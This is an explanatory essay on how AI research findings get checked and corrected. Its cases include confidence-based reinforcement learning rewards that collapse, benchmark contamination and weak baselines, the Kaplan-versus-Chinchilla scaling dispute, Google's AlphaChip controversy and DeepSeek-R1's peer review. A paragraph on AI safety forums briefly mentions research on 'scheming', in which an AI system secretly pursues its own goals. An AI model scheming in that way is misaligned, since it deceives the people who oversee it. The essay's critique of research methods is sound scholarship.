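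The runs did find two bugs that no proof covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the software every Lean program relies on, where a request for an enormous block of memory produced a tiny one, so data could spill outside it. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's labels, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file whose label gave its contents as several billion gigabytes made lean-zip try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program, which has no such proofs, handles the file without trouble because it first compares the label with the file's size.

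## AI research in universities and open forums

Most claims in AI research rest on experiments, and few come with a proof that a computer can check. Researchers usually read about these claims first in preprints. Other teams may post preprints on the same idea within a month, long before a conference accepts or rejects the first paper.

In April 2025, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues posted a preprint on TTRL, a method for training a language model on problems that have no answer key. The next month, another team used the idea for a comparison in its own preprint. NeurIPS accepted Zuo's paper later that year. Yet *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026), itself a preprint, still lists Zuo's paper as a preprint, so readers cannot tell from its reference list which preprints have since passed review.

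Anyone can criticize a preprint, but the great majority probably get no meaningful scrutiny, according to *Preprinting in AI Ethics*. If enough later preprints repeat a claim, it can look established even if nobody outside the original group has tested it, as happened with the claim about β amyloid in muscle. AI researchers post most of their preprints on the archive arXiv. Since October 31, 2025, its moderators have required proof that a journal or conference has accepted a survey or position paper in computer science before they post it, as Singh (2025) reports. Papers reporting new experiments don't need such proof.

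### What public code makes possible

Supporters of this system point out that AI researchers can check one another's work far more easily than biologists can. A team that doubts a result can often download the program, the test questions and the trained model, and rerun the experiment in days. Several groups began trying to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's reasoning model, within days of its release. Referees rarely rerun experiments, and their verdicts depend partly on luck.

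Public code is often incomplete. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, describes AuditOwl, an AI system that compares a paper's claims with its code. The researchers ran it on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025. Eighty-seven had public code, but AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced for only eight. It also reported 609 discrepancies, typically seven per paper, many of them involving missing code or code that differed from the paper's description. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these reports and judged 10% of them wrong or trivial.

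If a script is missing, the result may still be true, but another team has to write its own version before it can rerun the experiment. If the new version gives a different answer, nobody knows which one is wrong.

Even with complete code, quick reuse mainly tests whether a method works. Relying on unreviewed work for such claims is uncomfortable but tolerable. It is riskier for claims about what a model has learned, for instance that it now reasons better and has not just improved on a particular test, because no one's program stops working if the claim is wrong. Outsiders also can't easily test a claim that depends on private data or undisclosed training details.

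### Training a model on its own confidence

Research on training language models to reason shows how fast this system can correct a claim, and what it corrects more slowly. These models learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches an answer key, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Supplying the answers is expensive. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model's own confidence instead of a match with the answer key.

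At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Zhao's reward, called self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, regardless of whether the answer is right. If there were only two possible tokens, an even split would score 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The model made seven attempts at each problem, and training favoured those with the highest average score.

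Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving it the answers. Its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 similar problems, rose from 54% to 61%, while a copy trained with the answers reached 64%. On a programming test, its score rose from 9% to 15%, while the copy did not improve. The team released its code and described the approach as "a scalable alternative" to training with answers.

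The next month, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, reported what happened when they trained the same model and several others on the same problems, using self-certainty and two similar rewards. Scores rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes to below where they had started. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH-500 were right, whether or not the model had presented them in the required format:

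| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The model had been solving 31 problems without presenting the answer as instructed, and a strict scoring program would mark those wrong. After 20 steps it had learned the format, so its official score rose, but it was not solving any more problems. After 40 steps it was solving 30 fewer. (The paper gives the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers. The two columns are swapped, a slip of the kind that Bianchi's checker looks for.)

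Zhang and colleagues think overconfidence caused the decline. Most of their models used words such as "but" and "wait" less often as training went on. Predictions of the next token tend to be uncertain at these points, so rewarding confidence makes models less likely to reconsider. However, a version of Qwen2.5 that had previously trained on a great deal of mathematics kept improving. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little or nothing, presumably because they had learned the format.

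*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) then compared five such rewards over longer training. One was the majority vote from TTRL, which rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. Several members of the team, including Zuo, had written the TTRL paper, so they were testing their own method. At first the majority vote worked as well as the answer key, or better. Later the model's answers became more uniform while its accuracy fell. The team tried many settings, and nearly all of them ended in decline. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

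Their explanation is that these rewards strengthen whichever answer the model already gives most often. Let *p* be the share of attempts that give that answer. In an idealised version of the training, each round multiplies the odds of that answer by a constant *k*, so the new share is *kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*). If *k* is 3, a share of 40% grows to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. That helps if the most common answer is right, but if the right answer started in second place with 35% of attempts, its share drops to 3% after the same three rounds.

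He and colleagues tested this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely, whether or not it was right. Other results were more favorable to the method. Training on problems that the model got wrong still led it to solve two problems it had not seen, and on small sets of problems the rewards stayed useful and the model did not collapse.

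Other groups therefore published a warning within about a month of Zhao's preprint and a systematic test within ten months, whereas the claims about depression genes took 16 years to correct. Zhao's measurements held up, since Zhang and He also saw early gains, but their experiments undermined the broader claim that a model can keep improving with no outside check on its answers. Both teams worked mainly with small models, so it is unclear how long larger ones would take to collapse.

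Researchers have continued to propose rewards of this kind. The 2026 preprint on gradient norms describes one, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026) cites that preprint and proposes another. Both cite Zhang's paper, so the warning had reached the researchers. Referees have also approved a study of the wider question, *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which was published at ICLR. It found that several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, such as that a single training example can be enough, hold mainly when the model can already solve the task in some of its attempts, which fits He's explanation.

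### Faults that a working system hides

Zhang and He found the collapse by training for longer, which any serious user might do. Some other faults in AI papers can go undetected through years of use.

**Weak baselines.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of them about confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained model than its developers had. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one would have done with a suitable prompt and settings. In Zhao's paper, a smaller Qwen2.5 model solved only 0.2% of grade-school arithmetic problems before training and 71% afterwards. Alibaba had reported that this model solved more than half of such problems when the prompt included a few worked examples. Training may have taught it little more than how to respond to a question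 without examples.

A team can also handicap the rival method by tuning it badly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an optimiser that Liu and colleagues presented in 2024 as better than the standard one. Another researcher, Jordan, found that Liu's team had not tuned the standard one properly. Jordan announced this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, saying the field would not value it. Giving both methods the same settings, as Zhao and colleagues did, can also be unfair, because settings that suit one may not suit the other.

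**Too few seeds.** A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a program makes while training a model and while the model writes its answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on standard mathematics tests, changing only the seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. One test has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. Several published improvements to a widely used small model were no larger than the variation in that model's own scores.

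Suppose two equally good methods have scores that vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each is run once, the newer one will win by more than 5 points about 24% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, reduces this to about 1%. Different hardware changed scores by up to 8 points, which extra runs on the same machine would not reveal.

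A test should use questions the model has not seen. If information from the test gets into the training data, a problem called leakage, the score partly measures memory. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2023 that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields that use machine learning. When they corrected the errors in studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models did no better than decades-old statistical methods.

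Developers train language models on so much of the internet that they may include test questions by accident. Researchers look for this by showing a model the beginning of a question and asking it to complete the rest. In 2025 Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave a Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed more than half of them word for word. It could do this for almost none of the questions published after its release. MATH-500 is one of the tests that Zhao and Zhang both used. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists this kind of contamination as one of three reasons to doubt many headline gains. The others are that teams let the trained model spend more effort than the baseline, and that training makes models guess confidently where they would have said "I don't know".

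Keeping the test questions out of the training data may not be enough to make a benchmark reliable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that models trained on a benchmark's official practice questions scored nearly as high as models trained on the test questions. If legitimate practice already brings a model close to the score it would get by cheating, the benchmark can't show whether a new method is better.

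**Benchmarks that measure something else.** A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and its name often promises a broad ability such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, all from papers that had passed peer review at leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% reported margins of error or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the others could not tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

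A benchmark can mislead even when all its questions are good. Bean and colleagues cite questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large ones. One remedy is to check whether models that do well on one test of an ability also do well on others, and whether the scores differ from those for unrelated abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks.

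All four faults mostly affect comparisons, which users have little reason to repeat. A company that adopts the new training method from the invented paper gets a good network whether or not the 20% saving is real. To check the saving, its engineers would have to train a second network with the old method and spend weeks tuning it, at great expense, to learn which of two working methods is better.

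People who repeat a published comparison of methods are usually developing the next method. They run the older method as their baseline and want to beat it, so they have little reason to tune it carefully. A field can therefore report steady progress for years without making much. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, some six years old, and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements their authors claimed.

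### Publishing a refutation

Conferences give researchers little reward for finding flaws in existing models. Critics of these models complain that referees accept their findings but reject their papers for not offering a better model, arguing that some other model might succeed. That argument is irrelevant if earlier researchers drew a conclusion from the model that failed. Showing that the model failed is useful even without a replacement.

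Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in June 2025 that the main AI conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They explain that these conferences cannot force authors to withdraw a flawed paper and have no regular way to attach a correction to it. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where a well-known author can ignore them. One of the proposal's examples is a privacy paper that ICML named as outstanding in 2022. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that its method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that one of its proofs assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to establish.

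Under the proposal, referees would accept a critique only if it was rigorous, constructive and aimed at a central claim of an influential paper. The criticized authors could respond. Schaeffer and colleagues considered the objection that the main conferences already accept strong refutations, and answered that referees are often indifferent to the older work or connected with its authors. They also admitted that refutations can be wrong. In one case, critics of a method for making image recognition harder to fool found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

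The people who proposed the track chose not to call it "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. For example, several well-known papers had warned that AI models would degrade as they learned from text and images made by earlier models. In those experiments, each new model trained only on the previous model's output, and anyone who repeated them exactly would have found the same degradation. Critics, including some of the track's proposers, showed that the damage largely disappears if the original human data is kept in the training set.

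NeurIPS accepted the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues for its 2025 track of position papers, but no major conference appears to have created the refutations track they proposed. The closest thing so far is the narrower Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has invited people to repeat published results since 2018. It became an official part of the conference for the first time in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. The organisers accepted 16 papers, which the authors are due to present in Sydney on December 10, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026). The challenge's call also invites researchers to test whether findings hold more generally, so some critiques of the kind Schaeffer wants may fit there.

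### AI safety research on forums

AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing harm, have gone further than most in replacing peer review with discussion. Many publish first on the forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where other researchers comment within days.

Defenders argue that these forums sort research better than review before publication does. Every specialist can see all the new work in the field, and only one needs to recognise a promising idea and alert the others. Readers from outside the specialty can rely on the votes and comments. Because comments are public, everyone can benefit from a good criticism, and a careless critic loses some reputation, unlike an anonymous referee.

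Chandak, Goel and Prabhu posted their criticism of weak baselines online, including on LessWrong, without needing a referee's approval. Votes are less trustworthy than this kind of criticism, since readers may copy one another. The forums may also work well partly because little money depends on them. If funders awarded grants based on how posts were received, authors would have a reason to campaign for votes.

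Others in the field want more of this work in academic form. In a 2023 LessWrong post, the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in academic venues. They say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write academic papers, and are too busy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which describes the post, adds that many of them expect very powerful AI within a few years and think they can't spare the time.

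The main argument for academic norms is that most machine learning researchers don't read the forums, so good ideas there may not reach the people who build AI systems. An author who writes for strangers also has to define terms and compare the work with earlier research, and may find that somebody has already done the same work. Sceptics reply that this takes time away from research, and that specialists in every field write mainly for each other. An active author can also reach more outsiders with a blog than with a paper. Both sides could often settle for a carefully written preprint, which reaches academics without waiting for referees. But many forum posts present arguments rather than experiments, and arXiv now requires computer science position papers to pass peer review before they are submitted.

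A more serious charge is that the field is too closed to notice its own mistakes. Transformer, whose main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety research, reports that many of the researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, depend on the same few donors and are close friends. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, rediscover existing methods. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s studies of ape language. The ape researchers wanted to believe that their animals had learned language, and read too much into their signs. Summerfield's team argues for stricter experiments because it takes the danger of scheming seriously.

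One reply is that speed matters more. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world" for people working on the newest models. Another reply is that academics are also a small community, and a closed group that started its own journal would mostly review its own work.

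The second reply is a good argument against expecting peer review alone to cure insularity, but it doesn't answer the charge, because extra readers help little if they all share the same assumptions. Practical use won't expose the mistakes that come from those assumptions either. Whether a model is scheming or only imitating stories about scheming is a question about why it behaves as it does, and the model may be just as useful in both cases. The Alignment Forum makes such mistakes harder to catch by admitting only people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A journal editor could send a paper on scheming to a psychologist who studies animal minds, whereas a forum depends on one happening to read it.

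## AI research inside companies

In late May 2024 Elon Musk advertised jobs at his new company, xAI, and Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, mocked the advertisement. Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years. According to VentureBeat, LeCun answered that he had published over 80 technical papers since January 2022. When the argument turned to secrecy, LeCun wrote that unpublished work is "definitely not science". Benzinga reports that Musk called this "one of the dumbest things anyone has ever said".

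LeCun said that research has to be correct, reproducible and described in enough detail for others to use. EMEA Tribune quotes him as writing that someone who keeps it secret and turns it into a product "might die rich" but would end up bitter and largely forgotten. After more objections, he added that a paper doesn't have to pass peer review, and that a clear explanation on a website with public code would do.

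Musk and LeCun had conflated the question of whether secret work can be reliable with the question of whether outsiders can know that it is. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way for strangers to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method a few years later, and it became known as RSA. GCHQ revealed Cocks's work only in 1997. His mathematics was already sound in 1973, which supports Musk, but for 24 years nobody outside the intelligence services could check, attack or build on Cocks's work, which supports LeCun.

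The number of papers LeCun had written has no bearing on either question. Jeffrey Funk writes in Mind Matters' *Musk and LeCun Have a Superficial Debate About Science* that LeCun should have described his advances.

### What a company tests and what it publishes

A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars training a model has the same reason to test a method as a drug company has to repeat an experiment before developing a drug. Its engineers usually try a change on a series of small models, each larger than the last, and drop it if the benefit disappears as the models grow. Other teams want their own ideas in the final model, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses in competing ones. Once the model is on sale, customers who find it slow or unreliable can move to a rival.

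These checks can be stricter than a referee's, but outsiders see only what the company decides to publish, and it publishes partly to attract customers, investors and staff. If it runs twenty tests and publishes only the ten in which its new model came first, it misleads readers much as a team studying depression genes could by reporting only its best analysis.

Companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and computing power out of its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. LeCun argues that secrecy hampers progress (Shibu, 2024, *Meta’s AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*). Rivals who can't see a company's experiments may repeat its mistakes. Outsiders who doubt a published result often lack the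 data and code to test it, and few universities could afford the computing.

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so even its own tests don't show how that model would have done with a different method.

### How large a model to train

That gap allowed a mistake to spread through the AI industry for about two years. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly researchers at OpenAI, reported in the preprint *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of training text or the computing power. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Doubling the parameters, for instance, cut the loss by about 5%.

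A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. For each training token, a network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so doubling the model halves the amount of text the developer can afford to train on.

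Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computing should go toward making the model larger. In their results, the best number of parameters grew as the 0.73 power of the computing budget and the best number of tokens as the 0.27 power. By these figures, a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.4 times larger (10^0.73) and train it on about 1.9 times as much text (10^0.27).

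This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Developers trained most of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

This was dependent use in one sense, since the developers spent a great deal of money on the strength of the advice. But their success did little to test it, because each new model was trained with more computing than the last and would probably have outperformed it with any sensible balance of model size and training text. Nobody had compared these models with smaller ones trained on more text for the same budget.

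In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text.

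| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations (6 × *N* × *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla beat the other three models on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, which was over seven points higher than Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had taken nearly 50% more computing to train.

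The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results shows why:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text exactly. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. With the values that other researchers later calculated, Gopher's loss is about 0.18 above *E*, with 0.05 due to its size and 0.13 to its short training. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.16 above *E*, with 0.08 due to each. By the rough count in the table, Chinchilla's training used 17% more computing than Gopher's, but the formula implies that training Gopher on 17% more text would have closed less than a third of the gap between the two models' losses.

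The same formula implies that a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher with about half the computing. Published estimates of the waste are similar. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new advice saved 1.75-fold for models on the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold, or three-quarters of the computing, on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, puts the saving at 3.7-fold for the computing budgets of 2023.

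These estimates are a theoretical comparison of two training recipes, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that nobody knows which recipe many developers followed. The estimates also leave out the computation needed to run the models after training. A model with 280 billion parameters needs about four times as much computation for each word it writes as one with 70 billion.

### Where the error came from

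Developers usually reduce the size of a model's training steps towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues planned this reduction for one long run, then used the loss at earlier points, when the steps were still large, as the results for shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this had caused the error by making short runs look worse than they were.

Porian and colleagues tested this explanation in 2024, using more than 900 training runs. They first copied the important parts of Kaplan's set-up and got nearly the same advice. Then they corrected one feature at a time and watched what happened to the exponent, the power of the computing budget at which the best model size grows:

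| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computing used by the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also shrinking the steps to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with no shrinking | 0.50 |

The change that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed made almost no difference. The final layer of a network turns its calculations into a probability for every possible token, and in small models this layer accounts for most of the computation. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out, which understated the computation by about 90% for the smallest models and about 10% for the larger ones.

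Training begins with a warm-up, during which the steps gradually grow to full size. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, but the best training run for a small model was often no longer than that. Small models therefore had to train on more text than they needed just to finish warming up. This made their need for text look too high, so the amount needed seemed to grow very slowly as computing budgets rose.

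Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the error to another omission. Kaplan and colleagues did not count a model's embeddings, the table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Embeddings are a tiny share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a very small model's. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

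The two explanations overlap, and neither depends on the schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed. Much as with Adam and batch normalisation, DeepMind's advice was right but its explanation of the earlier mistake was wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a related explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training.

Outsiders could have found these faults much sooner. The largest computing budget in Porian's experiments was about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's, so a university group could have shown in 2020 that the old advice depended on how Kaplan and colleagues counted. Only a company could easily have confirmed the new advice at full size, because training Chinchilla would take 47 years on one chip running at 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for one of the best chips in 2023. Researchers had little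 reason to look for the faults, because models built on the old advice kept getting better.

### Mistakes in the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best proportions in three ways, and the third, the formula above, contained mistakes of its own. They did not release their data, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered much of it from a graph for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They read each dot's position from the image file and worked out each model's loss from the dot's colour, which gave them 240 usable runs with each loss accurate to about 0.01.

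"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" refitted DeepMind's formula for predicting a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, and got clearly different values. DeepMind's published values implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, not the 20 it had used for Chinchilla. DeepMind also put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. An estimate that precise would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had done only a few hundred.

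One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. The program that searched for the best fit averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that they met the program's stopping condition too early. The paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the penalty for too little text by about 13% at typical sizes. With both mistakes corrected, the third method gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the same as the other two.

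NeurIPS accepted a version of DeepMind's "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" in 2022 and gave it an award. Referees could not have seen the fault in the program used for one of the paper's fits, but they could have seen from the text that the reported uncertainty range was impossibly narrow. The paper's main advice, to increase model size and training data in equal proportion, still held because two other methods supported it and Chinchilla, the model trained according to it, had performed well.

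The Chinchilla result has since held up under another check. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the parameter counts DeepMind reported for its 50 models differed from those a standard calculation gives for their designs, by 7% on average and by up to 15%. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed close to 20 with either set of counts.

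Using such a formula to predict much larger models is riskier. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training results by DeepMind's method. They then searched for other versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well, and compared their predictions for models with up to 300 times more computing. The predicted amounts of computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 for one set of results and 146 for another. A more thorough search for the best fit usually narrows the range, but in an artificial example two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. A company can reduce this uncertainty by training a few medium-sized models before the big one, but a reader who has only the published curve can't.

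Developers no longer treat 20 training tokens per parameter as a target. That ratio gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model. A small model trained for longer than the ratio recommends costs more to train but less to run, which saves money if millions of people use it. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that better data requires fewer tokens.

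### Google's chip layouts

Researchers settled the question of model size within a few years because rival teams could test the competing recipes themselves. A dispute over a method Google uses to design chips has been much harder to settle, even though *Nature*'s referees approved the paper describing it.

A block of a modern chip can contain hundreds of large components called macros, mostly memory units, and millions of tiny logic cells. Engineers try to place them so that the wires are short and don't crowd together, which can take weeks. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to place the macros one at a time. Other software then places the cells and estimates the length and crowding of the wires. Training uses these estimates to make the choices that led to good layouts more likely. The team trained the network on earlier blocks before using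 it on a new one. They reported in *Nature* in June 2021 that the method produced layouts as good as human experts' or better in under six hours.

Google put the layouts into its own AI chips. It says it used the method, now called AlphaChip, to lay out 10 blocks of one chip in 2023, 15 of another and 25 of the next generation, and that the wires were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in the experts' layouts.

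The first critics, a group at Google that included the researcher Satrajit Chatterjee, wrote a paper arguing that older methods did better. Google said the paper did not meet its standards and declined to publish it. The company dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued. Rival teams inside a company can test a claim rigorously, but the public learned about this result only because newspapers reported the dispute.

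Andrew Kahng, of the University of California, San Diego, had written a friendly commentary on the paper for *Nature*. Google released code for the method in 2022, but some important parts were readable only by machines, so Kahng's group had to reconstruct them. In 2023 the group found that a commercial design tool and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, both generally beat Google's method. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and early on also accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck. Kahng withdrew the commentary, and *Nature* noted on the paper that its claims were under question.

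Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that Google's method was slower and produced worse results than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He also argued that the *Nature* paper left out most of the information needed to reproduce it.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that November in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They wrote that Kahng's group had never run the published method. The group, they said, had not first trained the system on earlier blocks, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect training experience and half as many graphics processors, had stopped training too early, and had tested the method on older kinds of chip. They also pointed out that *Nature*'s referees had approved the original paper, while Kahng's was an invited conference paper that nobody had refereed. Kahng's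 group defended skipping the earlier training by citing Google's own instructions, which said that training from scratch gave comparable results.

Google's critics say the paper compared AlphaChip with weak baselines, and Google says the critics tested a weakened version of AlphaChip. AI researchers often have this kind of dispute when they compare training methods. Outsiders can't easily judge either claim, because the layouts that matter most are Google's trade secrets.

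Google's chips show that the layouts function, but a block with wires 5% longer than necessary would function too. Adoption tells us a little more, because Google's engineers could have used a human layout for any block and chose AlphaChip's for more blocks each time. They evidently preferred its layouts to their colleagues'. Their preference is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best commercial software or well-tuned simulated annealing, which is what the critics dispute.

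Both sides also have money at stake. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. *Nature* investigated and did not retract the paper. In September 2024 it removed the note and published an addendum with more details of the method, and Google released a version of the network that it had already trained on its own blocks. Kahng's group published an updated assessment in 2025 and did not withdraw its conclusions. A fair comparison would need a modern chip block available to both sides, equal computing and tuning time, and a third party to score the finished layouts.

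### DeepSeek-R1 in Nature

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a preprint, and let anyone download the model. *Nature* published a refereed version of the paper on September 17. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, and it was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

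Other teams had already tested the DeepSeek paper's main practical claim, that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of reasoning to copy. Within weeks, several groups got similar gains from the same method on smaller models. One of these efforts was at the AI company Hugging Face, where Lewis Tunstall worked on an open copy of R1. Tunstall was also one of *Nature*'s referees, so at least one referee knew the method from trying to reproduce it.

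Outside teams had also begun testing the preprint's explanations. The preprint described the model learning to stop and reconsider its working. In February 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that several ordinary models already wrote phrases such as "let me check again" before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened an existing behavior.

The referees asked about things that nobody could learn by running the model. In response, DeepSeek described the kinds of data it had trained on, said more about safety, and toned down language that made the model sound human. According to *Nature*, DeepSeek also explained how it had tried to keep test questions out of the training data, and added tests published after the model's release. The supplementary material gave the cost of training for the first time, as $294,000 on top of about $6 million for R1's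 base model. Outsiders still have to take that figure on trust, since R1 would work equally well if the true cost had been ten times higher.

The most sensitive question was whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, as media reports had suggested. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web text and would have picked up any AI-written text there. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' results showed that the training method was good enough without copying.

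Those results show that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's answers, but they don't show that it didn't use them. Checking that would require the training data, which DeepSeek has not published. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on American models' output on an industrial scale. The accusation concerns the companies' general practice and does not settle what went into R1.

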